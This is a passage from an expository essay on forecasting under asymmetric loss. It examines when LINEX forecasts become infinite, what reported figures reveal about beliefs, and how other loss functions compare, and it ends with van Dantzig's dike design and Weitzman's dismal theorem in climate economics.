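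Moving the limit is a useful check on any infinite forecast. The house's valuation is the same for every limit from zero down to minus $30 million, so the infinity is an artefact of the model. But reasonable limits for the river give very different forecasts, so someone has to find out how high the water can go.

Sometimes the extreme outcomes are the reason for making the calculation. A bank holds capital against operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems, mainly so that it can survive a rare huge one. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) models the size of these losses as lognormal with an unknown mean and variance, which brings in both sources of heavy tails described above. A loss a thousand times the usual size is possible, unlike a negative house price. The same holds for the climate catastrophes to which the economist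 Martin Weitzman applied this mathematics. Truncating the distribution would make the forecast finite in these cases too, but the forecast would then depend largely on the choice of cut-off.

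## How much does the reported figure still say about the forecaster's beliefs?

An infinite forecast shows only that M(a) is infinite, but a finite one can contain far more. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast still determines the forecaster's probability at any finite a, however steep the penalty. A reader who knows a can recover that probability if the forecaster reports enough decimal places.

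### Getting the probability back

Solving the yes-or-no forecast for p gives

p = (exp(af) − 1)/(exp(a) − 1)

A reader who sees 0.540 and knows that a is 10 can work out that the forecaster's probability is 1 percent. Because f* rises strictly with p at every finite steepness, a reader who knows a and has unlimited decimals can recover p exactly, even at a = 1,000.

If the outcome can take more than two values, neither a single reported figure nor the mean is enough to identify the whole distribution. At a = 0.4 per foot, a hydrologist with a normal distribution reports 54 feet whether her mean is 49 feet and her standard deviation 5, or her mean is 53.2 and her standard deviation 2. A second report at a = 0.2 would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 51.5 feet in the first and 53.6 in the second. If she reported f* for every a in some interval, however short, and M(a) was finite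 there, she would reveal her entire distribution, because the values of a moment generating function on an interval determine the distribution.

### What rounding removes

Once p exp(a) is much larger than one, the inversion is close to

p ≈ exp(−a(1 − f))

An error of δ in the figure multiplies the inferred probability by exp(aδ). Rounding to two decimals changes that probability by at most about 5% when a = 10, but by a factor of up to about 150 when a = 1,000, so a reader can then learn almost nothing useful from the rounded figure.

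| Printed figure | Probabilities that print this way at a = 10 | Probabilities that print this way at a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | above 95% | above 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 86% to 95% | one in 3.3 million to 0.7% |
| 0.98 | 78% to 86% | one in 72 billion to one in 3.3 million |
| 0.50 | 0.64% to 0.70% | 10^−219 to 10^−215 |

At a = 1,000, all probabilities above one in a billion fall in the top 2 percent of the scale. The rest of the scale covers probabilities so small that no forecaster could have grounds for choosing one over another.

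Reporting more decimals solves this problem. With four decimals, a figure of 0.9931 at a = 1,000 puts p between 0.096 and 0.106 percent. Each tenfold increase in a requires only about one more decimal for the same precision, but the forecaster has to know to report it.

### The same figure from different beliefs

A reader who doesn't know a, the steepness of the penalty, can't recover the forecaster's probability from the reported figure, even with extra decimals. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1 percent and uses a = 1,000, while another gives it 50 percent and uses a = 100. Both report 0.9931 because the first forecaster's steeper penalty offsets the lower probability.

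For every probability p below 0.9931, exactly one steepness a produces this figure. A reader who knows only that a is positive therefore learns only that p is below 0.9931. A rough idea of a still leaves p uncertain, because doubling a squares the inferred probability. If a is between 500 and 1,000, p could be anything from 0.1 to 3.2 percent. *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions* (Monostoriné Grolmusz, 2023) shows that loss functions with completely different asymmetry can fit the same past errors, so those errors are an unreliable guide to a.

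### Asking for more figures

The reader can infer a by also asking the same forecaster for a figure on the opposite event. Her probabilities for "flood" and "no flood" must add up to one, and only one positive value of a gives inferred probabilities that do. The forecaster with a belief of 50 percent and a = 100 reports 0.9931 for both events. The one with a belief of 0.1 percent and a = 1,000 reports 0.9931 for a flood and 0.999999 for no flood. Inverting this second pair with a = 100 gives probabilities that add up to about 1.5, while a = 1,000 gives 0.001 and 0.999.

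This assumes she applies the same a to both questions. If she chose a steep penalty because missing a flood is a disaster, she has no reason to use it for "no flood", where the heavily penalized error would be failing to foresee a dry year.

Liebrich and Wang (2026), in *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They consider a regulator who sees the risk figures that a bank assigns to many positions but not the probability model behind them. The measures they study include the entropic risk measure, which has the same formula as f*. They show that, for any finite a, its values for all outcomes determine the underlying probabilities, even if the regulator doesn't know a.

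Their argument is to shrink the outcome. If one multiplies Y by a small number t, works out the forecast and divides it by t, the result is

(1/(at)) ln E[exp(atY)]

Scaling the outcome Y by t and dividing the resulting forecast by t gives the forecast of Y at steepness a × t. As t goes to zero, this tends to the ordinary mean for any a, and for a yes-or-no event the mean is the forecaster's probability p. Suppose a forecaster with a = 1,000 believes an event has a 0.1 percent chance, and the event counts as 0.00001 instead of 1. Her forecast divided by 0.00001 is 0.001005, almost exactly her probability, because the extreme penalty has little effect when the outcome is this small.

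Liebrich and Wang also show that figures for events alone are enough to find both the probabilities and a. Divide an event into n parts of equal probability and add up the figures for the parts. As n grows, the total approaches

p × (exp(a) − 1)/a

Applying the procedure to an event that is certain gives the multiplier, which determines a. The multiplier is the same for every event, so dividing the result for any other event by it gives that event's probability, p. The theorem requires a probability model in which every event can be divided into parts of any smaller probability, which rules out a model with only a few possible states of the world.

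They call their results purely theoretical, with good reason. At a = 1,000, the total is close to its limit only if each part has a probability far below 10^−434. A simpler way to find the forecaster's probability for a single event is to compare it with a lottery. If she reports the same figure for a flood as for drawing the one red ball from an urn of a thousand, her probability of a flood is 0.1 percent, whatever a is. But this too requires the same a for the flood and the urn, and figures with enough decimals to distinguish one red ball from two.

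### What is left in the limit

None of these methods works in the limit as a goes to infinity. The forecaster then reports 1 for every event she thinks possible and 0 for every event with probability zero, so the red ball, the flood and the absence of a flood all get a 1. Shrinking the outcome doesn't help either, because the upper limit shrinks by the same factor and dividing by that factor restores it.

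Liebrich (2022), in *Are Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals Unique?*, shows that two probability models that agree on which events have probability zero give the same upper limit for every outcome, however much they otherwise disagree. A forecaster's upper limits for every outcome anyone could define would therefore reveal only which events she gives probability zero.

Liebrich also proves that this kind of failure is rare. The result covers any rule that turns an outcome's distribution into one number and never gives a lower number to a higher outcome. For outcomes with finitely many values, and probability models that allow the fine division described above, the rule's figures are compatible with only one model unless the rule is constant or depends only on the smallest and largest possible values. Means, medians and LINEX forecasts at finite a are not among these exceptions,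 but the limit is, so it belongs to the only family of non-constant rules that can leave the probabilities completely undetermined.

### How much evidence moves the figure

Suppose new evidence lowers the forecaster's probability of an event from 50 percent to 1 percent. At a = 10, this large change in belief is easy to see, because the reported figure falls from 0.931 to 0.540. At a = 1,000, the figure falls only from 0.9993 to 0.9954. In general, it falls by about the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one, divided by a.

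At a = 1,000, the forecaster would need about 217 independent pieces of evidence, each cutting the odds of the event tenfold, to lower the reported figure from 0.9993 to 0.5. Few scientific questions have that much evidence. Someone following such a forecast for years would see it barely move, and could easily conclude that nobody had learned anything.

In the limit, the reported figure is the top of the range of outcomes the forecaster considers possible, so it falls only when evidence rules out the highest of them. Evidence can't raise the figure, because a forecaster who updates by conditional probability never gives a positive probability to something that had none. Studies that make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out leave the figure unchanged, however many there are.

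For a normal distribution, evidence about the spread can still change the figure a lot. For the Red River at a = 5 per foot, evidence that lowers the mean crest by 5 feet lowers the forecast by 5 feet, while a better model that leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation from 5 feet to 4 lowers the forecast by 22.5 feet. A reader who sees only the forecast could mistake this second drop for a fall in the expected crest, when it reflects only the forecaster's better knowledge.

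### Checking the figures against what happened

A forecaster's probabilities are *calibrated* if events to which she gives 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, use a definition that covers other kinds of figure. If we take all the cases that received the same figure and compute from their outcomes the quantity it was meant to report, the result should match the figure. Under this definition, yes-or-no events with a LINEX forecast of 0.540 at a = 10 should happen 1 percent of the time.

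The check therefore requires knowing the value of a. Without it, someone would expect those events to happen 54 percent of the time and wrongly conclude that a perfectly calibrated forecaster is very poorly calibrated. A mismatched score can also rank a well-informed forecaster below an ignorant one, as in Gneiting's simulation. If events have a true probability of 0.1 percent, a forecaster who knows this and uses a = 10 reports 31.4 percent for each. Her average squared error is about nine times that of someone who reports 10 percent, which is a hundred times the true probability.

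Even a checker who knows *a* may be misled by a short record. With *a* = 1,000 and a true probability of 0.1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that the event never happens in 500 trials. The figure computed from the record is then 0, while the correct forecast is 0.9931. If the event happens once, the figure is 0.9938. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that figures computed from samples are too low on average for any uncertain outcome, because the logarithm is concave. A correct forecaster will therefore tend to look as if she forecasts too high. In the paper's simulations of insurers with gamma-distributed losses, the more risk-averse insurers still set their premiums significantly too low with 500 observations.

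In the limit, the check fails even with unlimited data on the events. A figure of 1 for a yes-or-no event is consistent with any outcome, because if the event never happens, the forecaster can say that it was possible but unlikely. The check therefore can't detect someone who reports 1 for everything.

Designing a better score can't fix this. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no scoring function makes the upper limit the unique best report. Suppose one did, and take two distributions, one with an upper limit of 50 feet and the other with 100. Under the first distribution, reporting 50 must have a better expected score than reporting 100. Now mix in a small share of the second. The upper limit of the mixture is 100 feet, however small the share, so reporting 100 must have the better expected score. But the expected score of each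 report changes only in proportion to the share, so for a small enough share 50 still scores better, which is a contradiction.

Asking for the full distribution doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under any proper scoring rule (one that gives the true distribution the best expected score), two distributions can have almost equal expected scores but very different upper limits. The problem is less severe at finite a, because LINEX loss is itself a score that rewards the correct f*.

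### Averaging several forecasters

People often average forecasts from several experts, which makes sense for probabilities. But averaging forecasts chosen to minimize expected LINEX loss can give figures that match no one's beliefs, or no possible beliefs.

Suppose two forecasters both use a = 1,000, and one assigns a flood a probability of 0.1 percent while the other assigns it 50 percent. The average of their probabilities is about 25 percent. But the average of their reported figures is 0.9962, which converts back to a probability of 2.2 percent, the geometric mean of the two. If they also report figures for "no flood", the average of those converts back to 70.7 percent, so the pooled probabilities of flood and no flood add up to only about 73 percent. If the second forecaster uses a = 100 instead, both report 0.9931 for the flood, even though the second thinks it is 500 times as likely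 as the first does.

If the forecasters all have the same known steepness a, the way to pool their figures is to convert each one back to a probability, average the probabilities and compute a new figure. The result is coherent, but when a is high, a small minority can determine it. Suppose 999 experts are certain that an event can't happen and one gives it a 1 percent chance. The average probability is one in 100,000. At a = 1,000, the pooled figure is 0.9885, not far below the 0.9954 that the dissenter would report alone. As a grows without bound, both figures approach 1, and they would do so even if the dissenter had put the chance at one in a trillion.

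## Is the collapse peculiar to LINEX loss?

Under almost any loss function, the best forecast rises to the upper limit of the outcome as the penalty for underprediction grows and the penalty for overprediction stays the same. Infinite forecasts under a moderate penalty are much less common and come mainly from the exponential in LINEX loss.

The rise is so general because the outcome has some positive probability of exceeding any forecast below its upper limit. A slightly higher forecast would therefore reduce the average penalty for underprediction. If we multiply that penalty by a large enough weight, the reduction outweighs the added penalty for overprediction. *Generalized quantiles as risk measures* (Bellini, Klar and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for a broad class of convex loss functions with such a weight, the best forecast stays within the range of the outcome and never falls as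 the weight rises.

Whether the optimal forecast is finite before that limit depends on how much a slightly higher forecast reduces the loss when the outcome is far above it. This reduction is constant under linear loss, proportional to the error under squared error and exponential in the error under LINEX. If the average reduction is infinite, a higher forecast is always better.

### Linear loss

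Suppose each foot of underprediction costs R times as much as a foot of overprediction. Raising the forecast by a small amount saves R times that amount if the outcome is higher and costs that amount if it is lower. The two balance when

P(Y > f*) = 1/(1 + R)

The best forecast is therefore a *quantile*, a level that the outcome exceeds with a given probability. Retailers use the same rule to decide how much stock to hold. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that one can read this forecast off the cumulative distribution whatever its shape. The forecast is finite for every finite R, even if the mean is infinite.

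At a = 0.4 per foot, the hydrologist's LINEX forecast was 54 feet when the standard deviation was known and infinite when it was estimated from ten past errors. At that steepness, LINEX loss penalizes a five-foot underprediction 3.9 times as heavily as a five-foot overprediction. Linear loss with the same ratio (R = 3.9) gives a forecast of 53.1 feet with the known standard deviation and 53.3 feet with the estimated one.

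The best forecast depends more on the tail of the distribution when R is very large. When R is one million, the best forecast for a normal distribution is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is 72.8 feet for the Red River. A Student t distribution based on ten past errors gives about 98 feet. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2, the chance of exceeding y is 1/y², so the forecast is √(1 + R), or about 1,000.

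Linear loss also avoids the trouble with Cressie's recipe, which tied a to the forecaster's uncertainty. At R ≈ 32, the best forecast is the level that the river has a 97 percent chance of staying below, however unsure the hydrologist is. Granger (1999) gives the general reason in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*. If rescaling every error multiplies all the losses by the same factor, the safety margin is a fixed number of standard deviations for any given shape of distribution. Linear and squared losses meet this condition, but LINEX doesn't.

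Even an exponential penalty need not make the optimal forecast infinite. Gneiting describes loss functions that apply the same increasing function to the forecast and the outcome before taking the linear loss. The same quantile is optimal for all of them. If that function is exp(ay), the loss from an underprediction is R times exp(aY) − exp(af), which grows exponentially with the outcome. But raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by the same amount however far the outcome is above it, so that distance doesn't affect the optimal forecast.

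The weakness of linear loss is that the forecast reveals little about the probability p of a yes-or-no event. The expected loss from a forecast f is Rp(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, a straight line in f, so the best forecast is 1 if the odds p/(1 − p) exceed 1/R and 0 if they are lower. At R = 1 million, a coin toss and a one-in-a-thousand event both get a forecast of exactly 1, so extra decimals can't distinguish them as they could under LINEX loss with a finite a. A reader can still find p by asking for forecasts at many values of R, because the forecast switches from 0 to 1 where R equals the odds against the event.

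### Asymmetric squared error

Now let the loss be We² for underprediction and e² for overprediction. The best forecast satisfies

W × (average underprediction) = average overprediction

where each average counts errors in the other direction as zero. Statisticians call the solution an *expectile*. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how far the outcomes lie from the forecast as well as on how often they exceed it, as *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality* (2026) notes.

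An expectile exists whenever the mean of Y is finite. If the variance is infinite, every forecast has an infinite expected loss, but the expected difference in loss between any two forecasts is still finite, so forecasts can be compared and exactly one is best. A lognormal outcome has a finite mean, so its expectile forecast is finite at every W, though its LINEX forecast is infinite at every positive a. *Expectile Asymptotics* (Holzmann and Klar, 2015) shows that expectiles computed from samples also converge to the true value if the mean is finite, though their errors need not be normally distributed when the variance is infinite. If the mean is infinite, so is the forecast, even at W = 1.

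For the Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2, the balance condition reduces to W = (f − 1)², so f* = 1 + √W. At W = 1 million, f* is 1,001, almost the same as under linear loss. *Tail risk inference via expectiles in heavy-tailed time series* (2020) gives the limiting ratio of expectile to quantile when W = R, which for a Pareto exponent k above 1 is (k − 1)^(−1/k). This ratio is 1 at k = 2, larger for heavier tails, which have infinite variance, and smaller for lighter Pareto tails.

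For a yes-or-no event, the balance condition is Wp(1 − f) = (1 − p)f, so

f* = pW/(pW + 1 − p)

The odds of the forecast, f*/(1 − f*), are W times the odds of the event. The penalty therefore adds ln W to the log-odds of every forecast and leaves the differences between them unchanged. At W = 1 million, the forecast is 0.999999 for a coin toss and 0.9990 for a one-in-a-thousand event. Both are close to 1, but their odds still differ by a factor of 999. Six pieces of evidence, each cutting the odds tenfold, lower the forecast for the coin toss to 0.5. Under LINEX loss with a = 1,000, reaching 0.5 took about 217 such pieces.

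Multiplying the penalty by W when the event happens produces the same shift under any strictly proper scoring rule. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that many of these rules already penalize errors asymmetrically. Without the added weight W, however, the best report is still p.

Rounding can erase the order of scores that log-odds would preserve. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, studied models that predict which of 24 bank products a customer will add next month. Few customers add any given product, so modelers often weight the positive cases more heavily, here by factors from 78 to more than 8 million. With these weights, a measure of ranking quality for each customer's top seven products fell from 0.808 to 0.117, where 1 is perfect. Because the weights differ between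 products, they shift the log-odds by different amounts, but this explains only 23 percent of the drop. Much of the rest came from models that didn't follow the formula exactly, and recalibrating each product's scores brought the measure back to 0.784. But the weighted models had stored 16.6 percent of their scores as exactly 1.0, and recalibration couldn't recover the order among those, which storing the log-odds would have preserved.

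Asymmetric squared error also gives more sensible forecasts of totals. For the hundred independent events with a probability of 1 percent each, LINEX loss at a = 10 gave a forecast of 54 for the total. Asymmetric squared error with W = 116 gives the same forecast as LINEX for each event, 0.540, but only 3.2 for the total. Bellini and colleagues prove that the expectile of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate expectiles when W is at least 1.

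### A fixed penalty for any miss

Sometimes the size of the miss hardly matters. If water tops a dike, the land behind it floods, whether the water was an inch too high or a yard. Suppose any miss costs K and each unit of f costs 1, so the expected loss is K P(Y > f) + f. For an exponential outcome with rate 1, this is K exp(−f) + f, and setting the derivative to zero gives

f* = ln K

for K above 1. Multiplying the penalty by a thousand adds only 6.9 to the forecast.

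The Dutch government faced this problem after the flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people. David van Dantzig, a mathematician working for the commission that planned the new defences, set out a solution in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956). He assumed that everything behind a dike is lost if the water rises above it, that the cost of heightening rises linearly and that high tides follow an exponential distribution. The best height then grows with the logarithm of the value at risk.

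TU Delft's *Optimization Example* works through the commission's figures for South Holland. The damage from a flood was 24.2 billion guilders, each metre of dike height cost 40.1 million, and the scale of the exponential distribution was 0.33 metres. With future losses discounted at 1.5 percent a year, the best height is 5.83 metres, which the sea exceeds about once in 125,000 years. If the damage were ten times as large, the best height would rise by only 0.76 metres.

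Van Dantzig thought that flood height had no practical upper limit, and remarked that a limit of 40 metres would mean the same as an infinite one. This is true for his loss function, because the best dike height depends on the probabilities of floods near the top of the dike and on the total probability above it, but not on how that probability is spread over higher floods. Under LINEX loss, however, the hydrologist's forecast depended heavily on the limit she chose.

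If f can't be negative, the best forecast under a fixed penalty is finite for every distribution and never exceeds K, since reporting zero would incur a loss of at most K. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the best forecast is 1 if p exceeds 1/K and 0 if p is lower, so it is as uninformative as under linear loss. The dike's height of 5.83 metres is more informative, because a reader who knows the distribution of tides can calculate the chance that water will overtop it. The total chance of a flood is higher, since dikes also fail in other ways. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for water levels expected once in 1,250 years often had a failure probability of around one in 100 a year.

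### Comparing the losses at the same penalty

To compare these losses with LINEX, we set a = 16.56, which makes the penalty for missing by one unit a million times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. In the table, R, W and K are all one million.

| Loss | A finite forecast requires | Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Exponential (rate 1) | Pareto (minimum 1, exponent 2) |
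|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | 4.75 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| Asymmetric squared | Finite mean | 4.12 | 11.5 | 1,001 |
| Fixed penalty | Nothing | 5.08 | 13.8 | 126 |
| LINEX | Finite M(a) | 8.28 | Infinite | Infinite |

For yes-or-no events, LINEX does better than the others:

| Loss | p = one in ten million | p = 0.1% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric squared | 0.091 | 0.9990 | 0.999999 |
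| Fixed penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LINEX | 0.057 | 0.583 | 0.958 |

An event's outcome is never more than 1, so the exponential has no extreme outcomes to magnify, and the LINEX forecasts stay well apart. They bunch together near 1 at a = 1,000 only because the ratio of the two penalties is then about 10^431. With W that large, the asymmetric squared-error forecast for a one-in-a-thousand event would have more than 400 nines after the decimal point, whereas the LINEX forecast is 0.9931.

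### Exponential loss on both sides

A forecaster might object that overprediction can be catastrophic too, and that the figure rises to the extreme only because LINEX treats overprediction so mildly. Granger considers a loss that is exponential in both directions:

L(e) = exp(ae) + exp(−ae) − 2

Its average is exp(−af) M(a) + exp(af) M(−a) − 2. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(2af) = M(a)/M(−a), so

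f* = (1/2a) ln(M(a)/M(−a))

For any symmetric distribution with finite M(a), this forecast is the mean. The hydrologist whose distribution is normal therefore reports 49 feet, however steep the penalty. For small a, the forecast is roughly the mean plus a²/6 times the third central moment, a measure of skewness, because the variance terms cancel.

The formula holds only if M(a) and M(−a) are both finite. If only the upper tail is heavy, the forecast is infinite, as under LINEX. If both tails are heavy, as with the Student t distribution, comparing two forecasts means subtracting one infinite average from another, so there is no best forecast. The hydrologist who estimated her variance from ten past errors therefore has no best forecast, even though her distribution is symmetric around 49 feet.

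For a yes-or-no event and large a, the formula is close to

f* ≈ 1/2 + ln(p/(1 − p))/(2a)

As a grows, this forecast tends to 1/2 for any p strictly between 0 and 1. At a = 10, the forecast for a one-in-a-thousand event is 0.157. At a = 1,000, it is 0.4965, and the forecast for an event with a 99.9 percent chance is 0.5035. A reader who knows a and has enough decimals can still recover p at any finite a, but not in the limit. Making both errors catastrophic therefore keeps the forecast away from 0 and 1 but does not make it informative. It may even mislead readers more, since they could take one half to mean that the event is as likely as not.

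More generally, if the outcome has finite lower and upper limits, the forecast tends to the midpoint between them, whatever the probabilities. Unequal penalties move that point but don't make it depend on the probabilities. Tsionas's *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting* uses a version with separate steepness on each side, which Granger also describes. If the steepness for underprediction, a, and the steepness for overprediction, b, grow in a fixed proportion, the forecast for an uncertain event tends to a/(a + b). A forecaster who sets a at twice b would end up reporting two thirds for both a coin toss and a one-in-a-billion event.

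## Does the economics of catastrophe meet the same problem?

A forecaster can avoid the infinite forecasts of LINEX loss by choosing another loss function. In climate economics, the same exponential follows from the usual description of how much people value consumption. The economist Martin Weitzman used it to argue that a heavy tail can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### The price of a sure unit of future consumption

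The model in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and an unknown amount C in the future, after subtracting the damage from climate change. Weitzman asks how much consumption society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future.

That depends on how much an extra unit is worth in each period. Economists usually assume *constant relative risk aversion*, which makes the value of an extra unit proportional to C^(−η). The coefficient η measures risk aversion, and 2 is a common choice. At η = 2, people whose consumption halves value an extra unit four times as much. If β is the weight society gives to future welfare relative to present welfare, the most it should pay today is

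price = β E[C^(−η)]

Economists call this price the *stochastic discount factor*.

Now let the outcome be the log loss of consumption, Y = −ln C. It is 0 if future consumption equals today's, 0.69 if consumption halves, 4.6 if it falls by 99 percent, and negative if it grows. Since C^(−η) is exp(ηY),

price = β E[exp(ηY)] = β M(η)

This is the moment generating function that determines the LINEX forecast, with risk aversion η as the steepness a. (Weitzman works with ln C, so the sign in his exponent is reversed.) Because the forecast is f* = (1/η) ln M(η), the price equals β exp(ηf*). Society would pay the same price if future consumption were certain to be exp(−f*).

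Suppose the growth in log consumption over two centuries is normally distributed with mean 2, or about 1 percent a year, and standard deviation 1. Then Y has mean −2 and variance 1, and at η = 2 the normal formula gives f* = −2 + 1 = −1. Median future consumption is 7.4 times today's, but society should value a sure future unit as if consumption were certain to be only 2.7 times today's, so the uncertainty raises the unit's price, though not dramatically.

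### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's theorem applies when the standard deviation is unknown. He writes future log consumption as μ + sZ, where Z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean μ is known, but the standard deviation s is inferred from n past observations and a prior proportional to s^(−k). He chose this form because it doesn't depend on the units of s. He also assumes that relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however low consumption falls, which is true whenever it is a constant η above zero.

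If Z is normal, the predictive distribution is a Student t, as it was for the hydrologist when she estimated her variance from ten past errors. The result also holds for other shapes, even for shocks that have a worst possible value. If Z is uniform, each possible value of s sets a lowest possible consumption, but s has no upper limit. Averaging over s gives a density that, beyond the largest deviation in the data, falls only as a power of the distance from μ, with exponent −(n + k).

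M(η) is then infinite for every positive η, as with the Pareto distribution under LINEX loss, and so is the price, however many observations society has. Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem*. The weight β can't prevent it, because β only multiplies an average that is already infinite.

Weitzman credits two earlier results. John Geweke showed in 2001 that learning about a normal distribution from data can make expected utility infinite under constant relative risk aversion. Michael Schwarz proved in a 1999 dissertation that an unknown scale produces a power-law tail. Weitzman combined these results and applied them to climate policy, where economists were arguing about how heavily to discount the future, and he thought the tail might matter more than the discount rate.

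The prior is open to question. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sees no good reason to treat uncertainty about the climate as an unknown scale for consumption growth. He adds that maximum entropy, another standard method of choosing a prior, would give s an exponential distribution, and that the tail would then be thin. The tail would be thinner than a power law, but if the shocks are normal, it would still be heavy enough to make the price infinite, because M(η) is then finite only if the prior falls exponentially in the variance s², not just in s. An exponential prior helps only with shocks that have a worst case, such as uniform ones, and only if c is large enough.

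Weitzman acknowledged that his evidence about the climate was rough. Using 22 studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007, he put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C at 5 percent. After allowing for feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, report that later work with temperature records had narrowed the upper tail, but they knew of no study that had tested whether the tails of the estimated distributions fall like a power or an exponential. The theorem is also about consumption, and there is hardly any evidence on how economies would cope with 7°C of warming.

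### A floor under consumption

To get a finite price, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. He chooses this minimum by analogy with the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. His parameter λ is the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own end. For individuals, λ is around 100 times yearly consumption. He thinks it must be much higher for a whole civilization, but nobody knows how high.

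At η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, which is about 1 percent when λ = 100 and about 0.1 percent when λ = 1,000. The floor caps the log loss at ln(1 + λ), so choosing λ is like choosing the highest crest a river could reach. Formally, Weitzman's theorem is that the price grows without bound as λ does.

In the growth example, suppose society estimates s from ten past observations with a typical size of 1, so Y has a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom.

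| Knowledge of s and value of λ | Floor on consumption | Chance of falling to the floor | Price divided by β | Certain consumption that gives the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s known to be 1, no floor | None | – | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| s estimated, λ = 100 | 0.01 | 3 in 100,000 | 1.1 | 0.97 |
| s estimated, λ = 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 in a million | 5.4 | 0.43 |
| s estimated, λ = 1 million | 0.000001 | 1 in 100 million | 15,000 | 0.008 |
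| s estimated, no floor | None | – | Infinite | 0 |

Median future consumption is 7.4 times today's in every row. Yet when λ is one million, society should value a guaranteed unit of future consumption as if its descendants were certain to consume less than 1 percent of what people consume now.

The discount rate has a real effect, though λ can have a larger one. Cutting the yearly discount on future welfare from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises β over two centuries about sixfold, from 0.13 to 0.82. Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 has nearly the same effect on the price. λ must be much larger than that for the tail to dwarf the discount rate, as Weitzman expects it to.

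Weitzman accepts that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change can be "distressingly dependent" on λ, and he defends the floor only as less artificial than the alternatives. He wants economists to study the worst outcomes more closely and stop presenting their estimates as precise, but he doesn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

### Nordhaus and the asteroid

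William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, thinks the theorem has unreasonable implications. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines an asteroid that might hit the Earth and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the probability of a hit is only 10^−1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive, so he prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

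Weitzman's floor already does this. At η = 2, the utility of consuming C is 1 + λ − 1/C above the floor and zero for a dead society. If a catastrophe with probability q would end society, expected utility today is (1 − q)λ. Setting that equal to the utility of a safe society that has paid for its safety gives the largest share of consumption worth paying:

qλ/(1 + qλ)

For a 0.5 percent risk, this is 33 percent of consumption at λ = 100 and 83 percent at λ = 1,000. Weitzman cites the second figure. For an asteroid with probability 10^−10, it is one ten-millionth of consumption at λ = 1,000. The share would exceed half only if λ were above 10^10, or above 10^1,000,000 for the rarest asteroid. The absurd conclusion therefore follows only if λ is infinite or implausibly large.

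One could try to infer λ from what societies spend. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth in any year, and the US government was spending $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. American consumers spent about $10 trillion a year at the time. If the $4 million were the most they would pay to remove the risk, λ would be about 40, less than the usual figure for a single person. But tracking asteroids doesn't remove the risk, and a budget isn't the most people would pay. Millner adds that the few people who set such budgets probably don't include the most risk-averse members of society.

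In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Weitzman agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argues that any method of removing the infinity leaves a number that depends on the details of the method. He also notes that Nordhaus uses constant relative risk aversion in his own climate model. If that assumption gives absurd answers in extreme cases, the model's treatment of extreme warming is in doubt too. This is a fair reply, and the table above shows that the number does depend on the method.

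A further argument of Weitzman's is weaker, because it is reasonable only if a floor, or some other bound, is already in place. He supposes a policymaker gives equal credence to a heavy-tailed model and a thin-tailed one, and says policy should lean towards the heavy-tailed model because the stakes there are so much higher. But M(η) averages over the models, so without a floor the price is infinite even if the policymaker gives the heavy-tailed model one chance in a billion.

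### The first unit and the whole transfer

Other critics pointed out that an infinite price need not imply an infinite payment. Weitzman's price applies to the first, infinitesimal unit that society sends to the future. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, argued in 2009 that an infinite price for this unit implies only that society should send more than an infinitesimal amount. Millner restates their argument as follows. If society can transfer an amount x with certainty, future consumption is C + x, which is never below x. The transfer is its own floor, and the value of a further unit can't exceed x^(−η). The best transfer makes an extra unit equally valuable in both periods:

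(1 − x)^(−η) = β E[(C + x)^(−η)]

Millner proves that under mild conditions exactly one x between 0 and 1 satisfies this.

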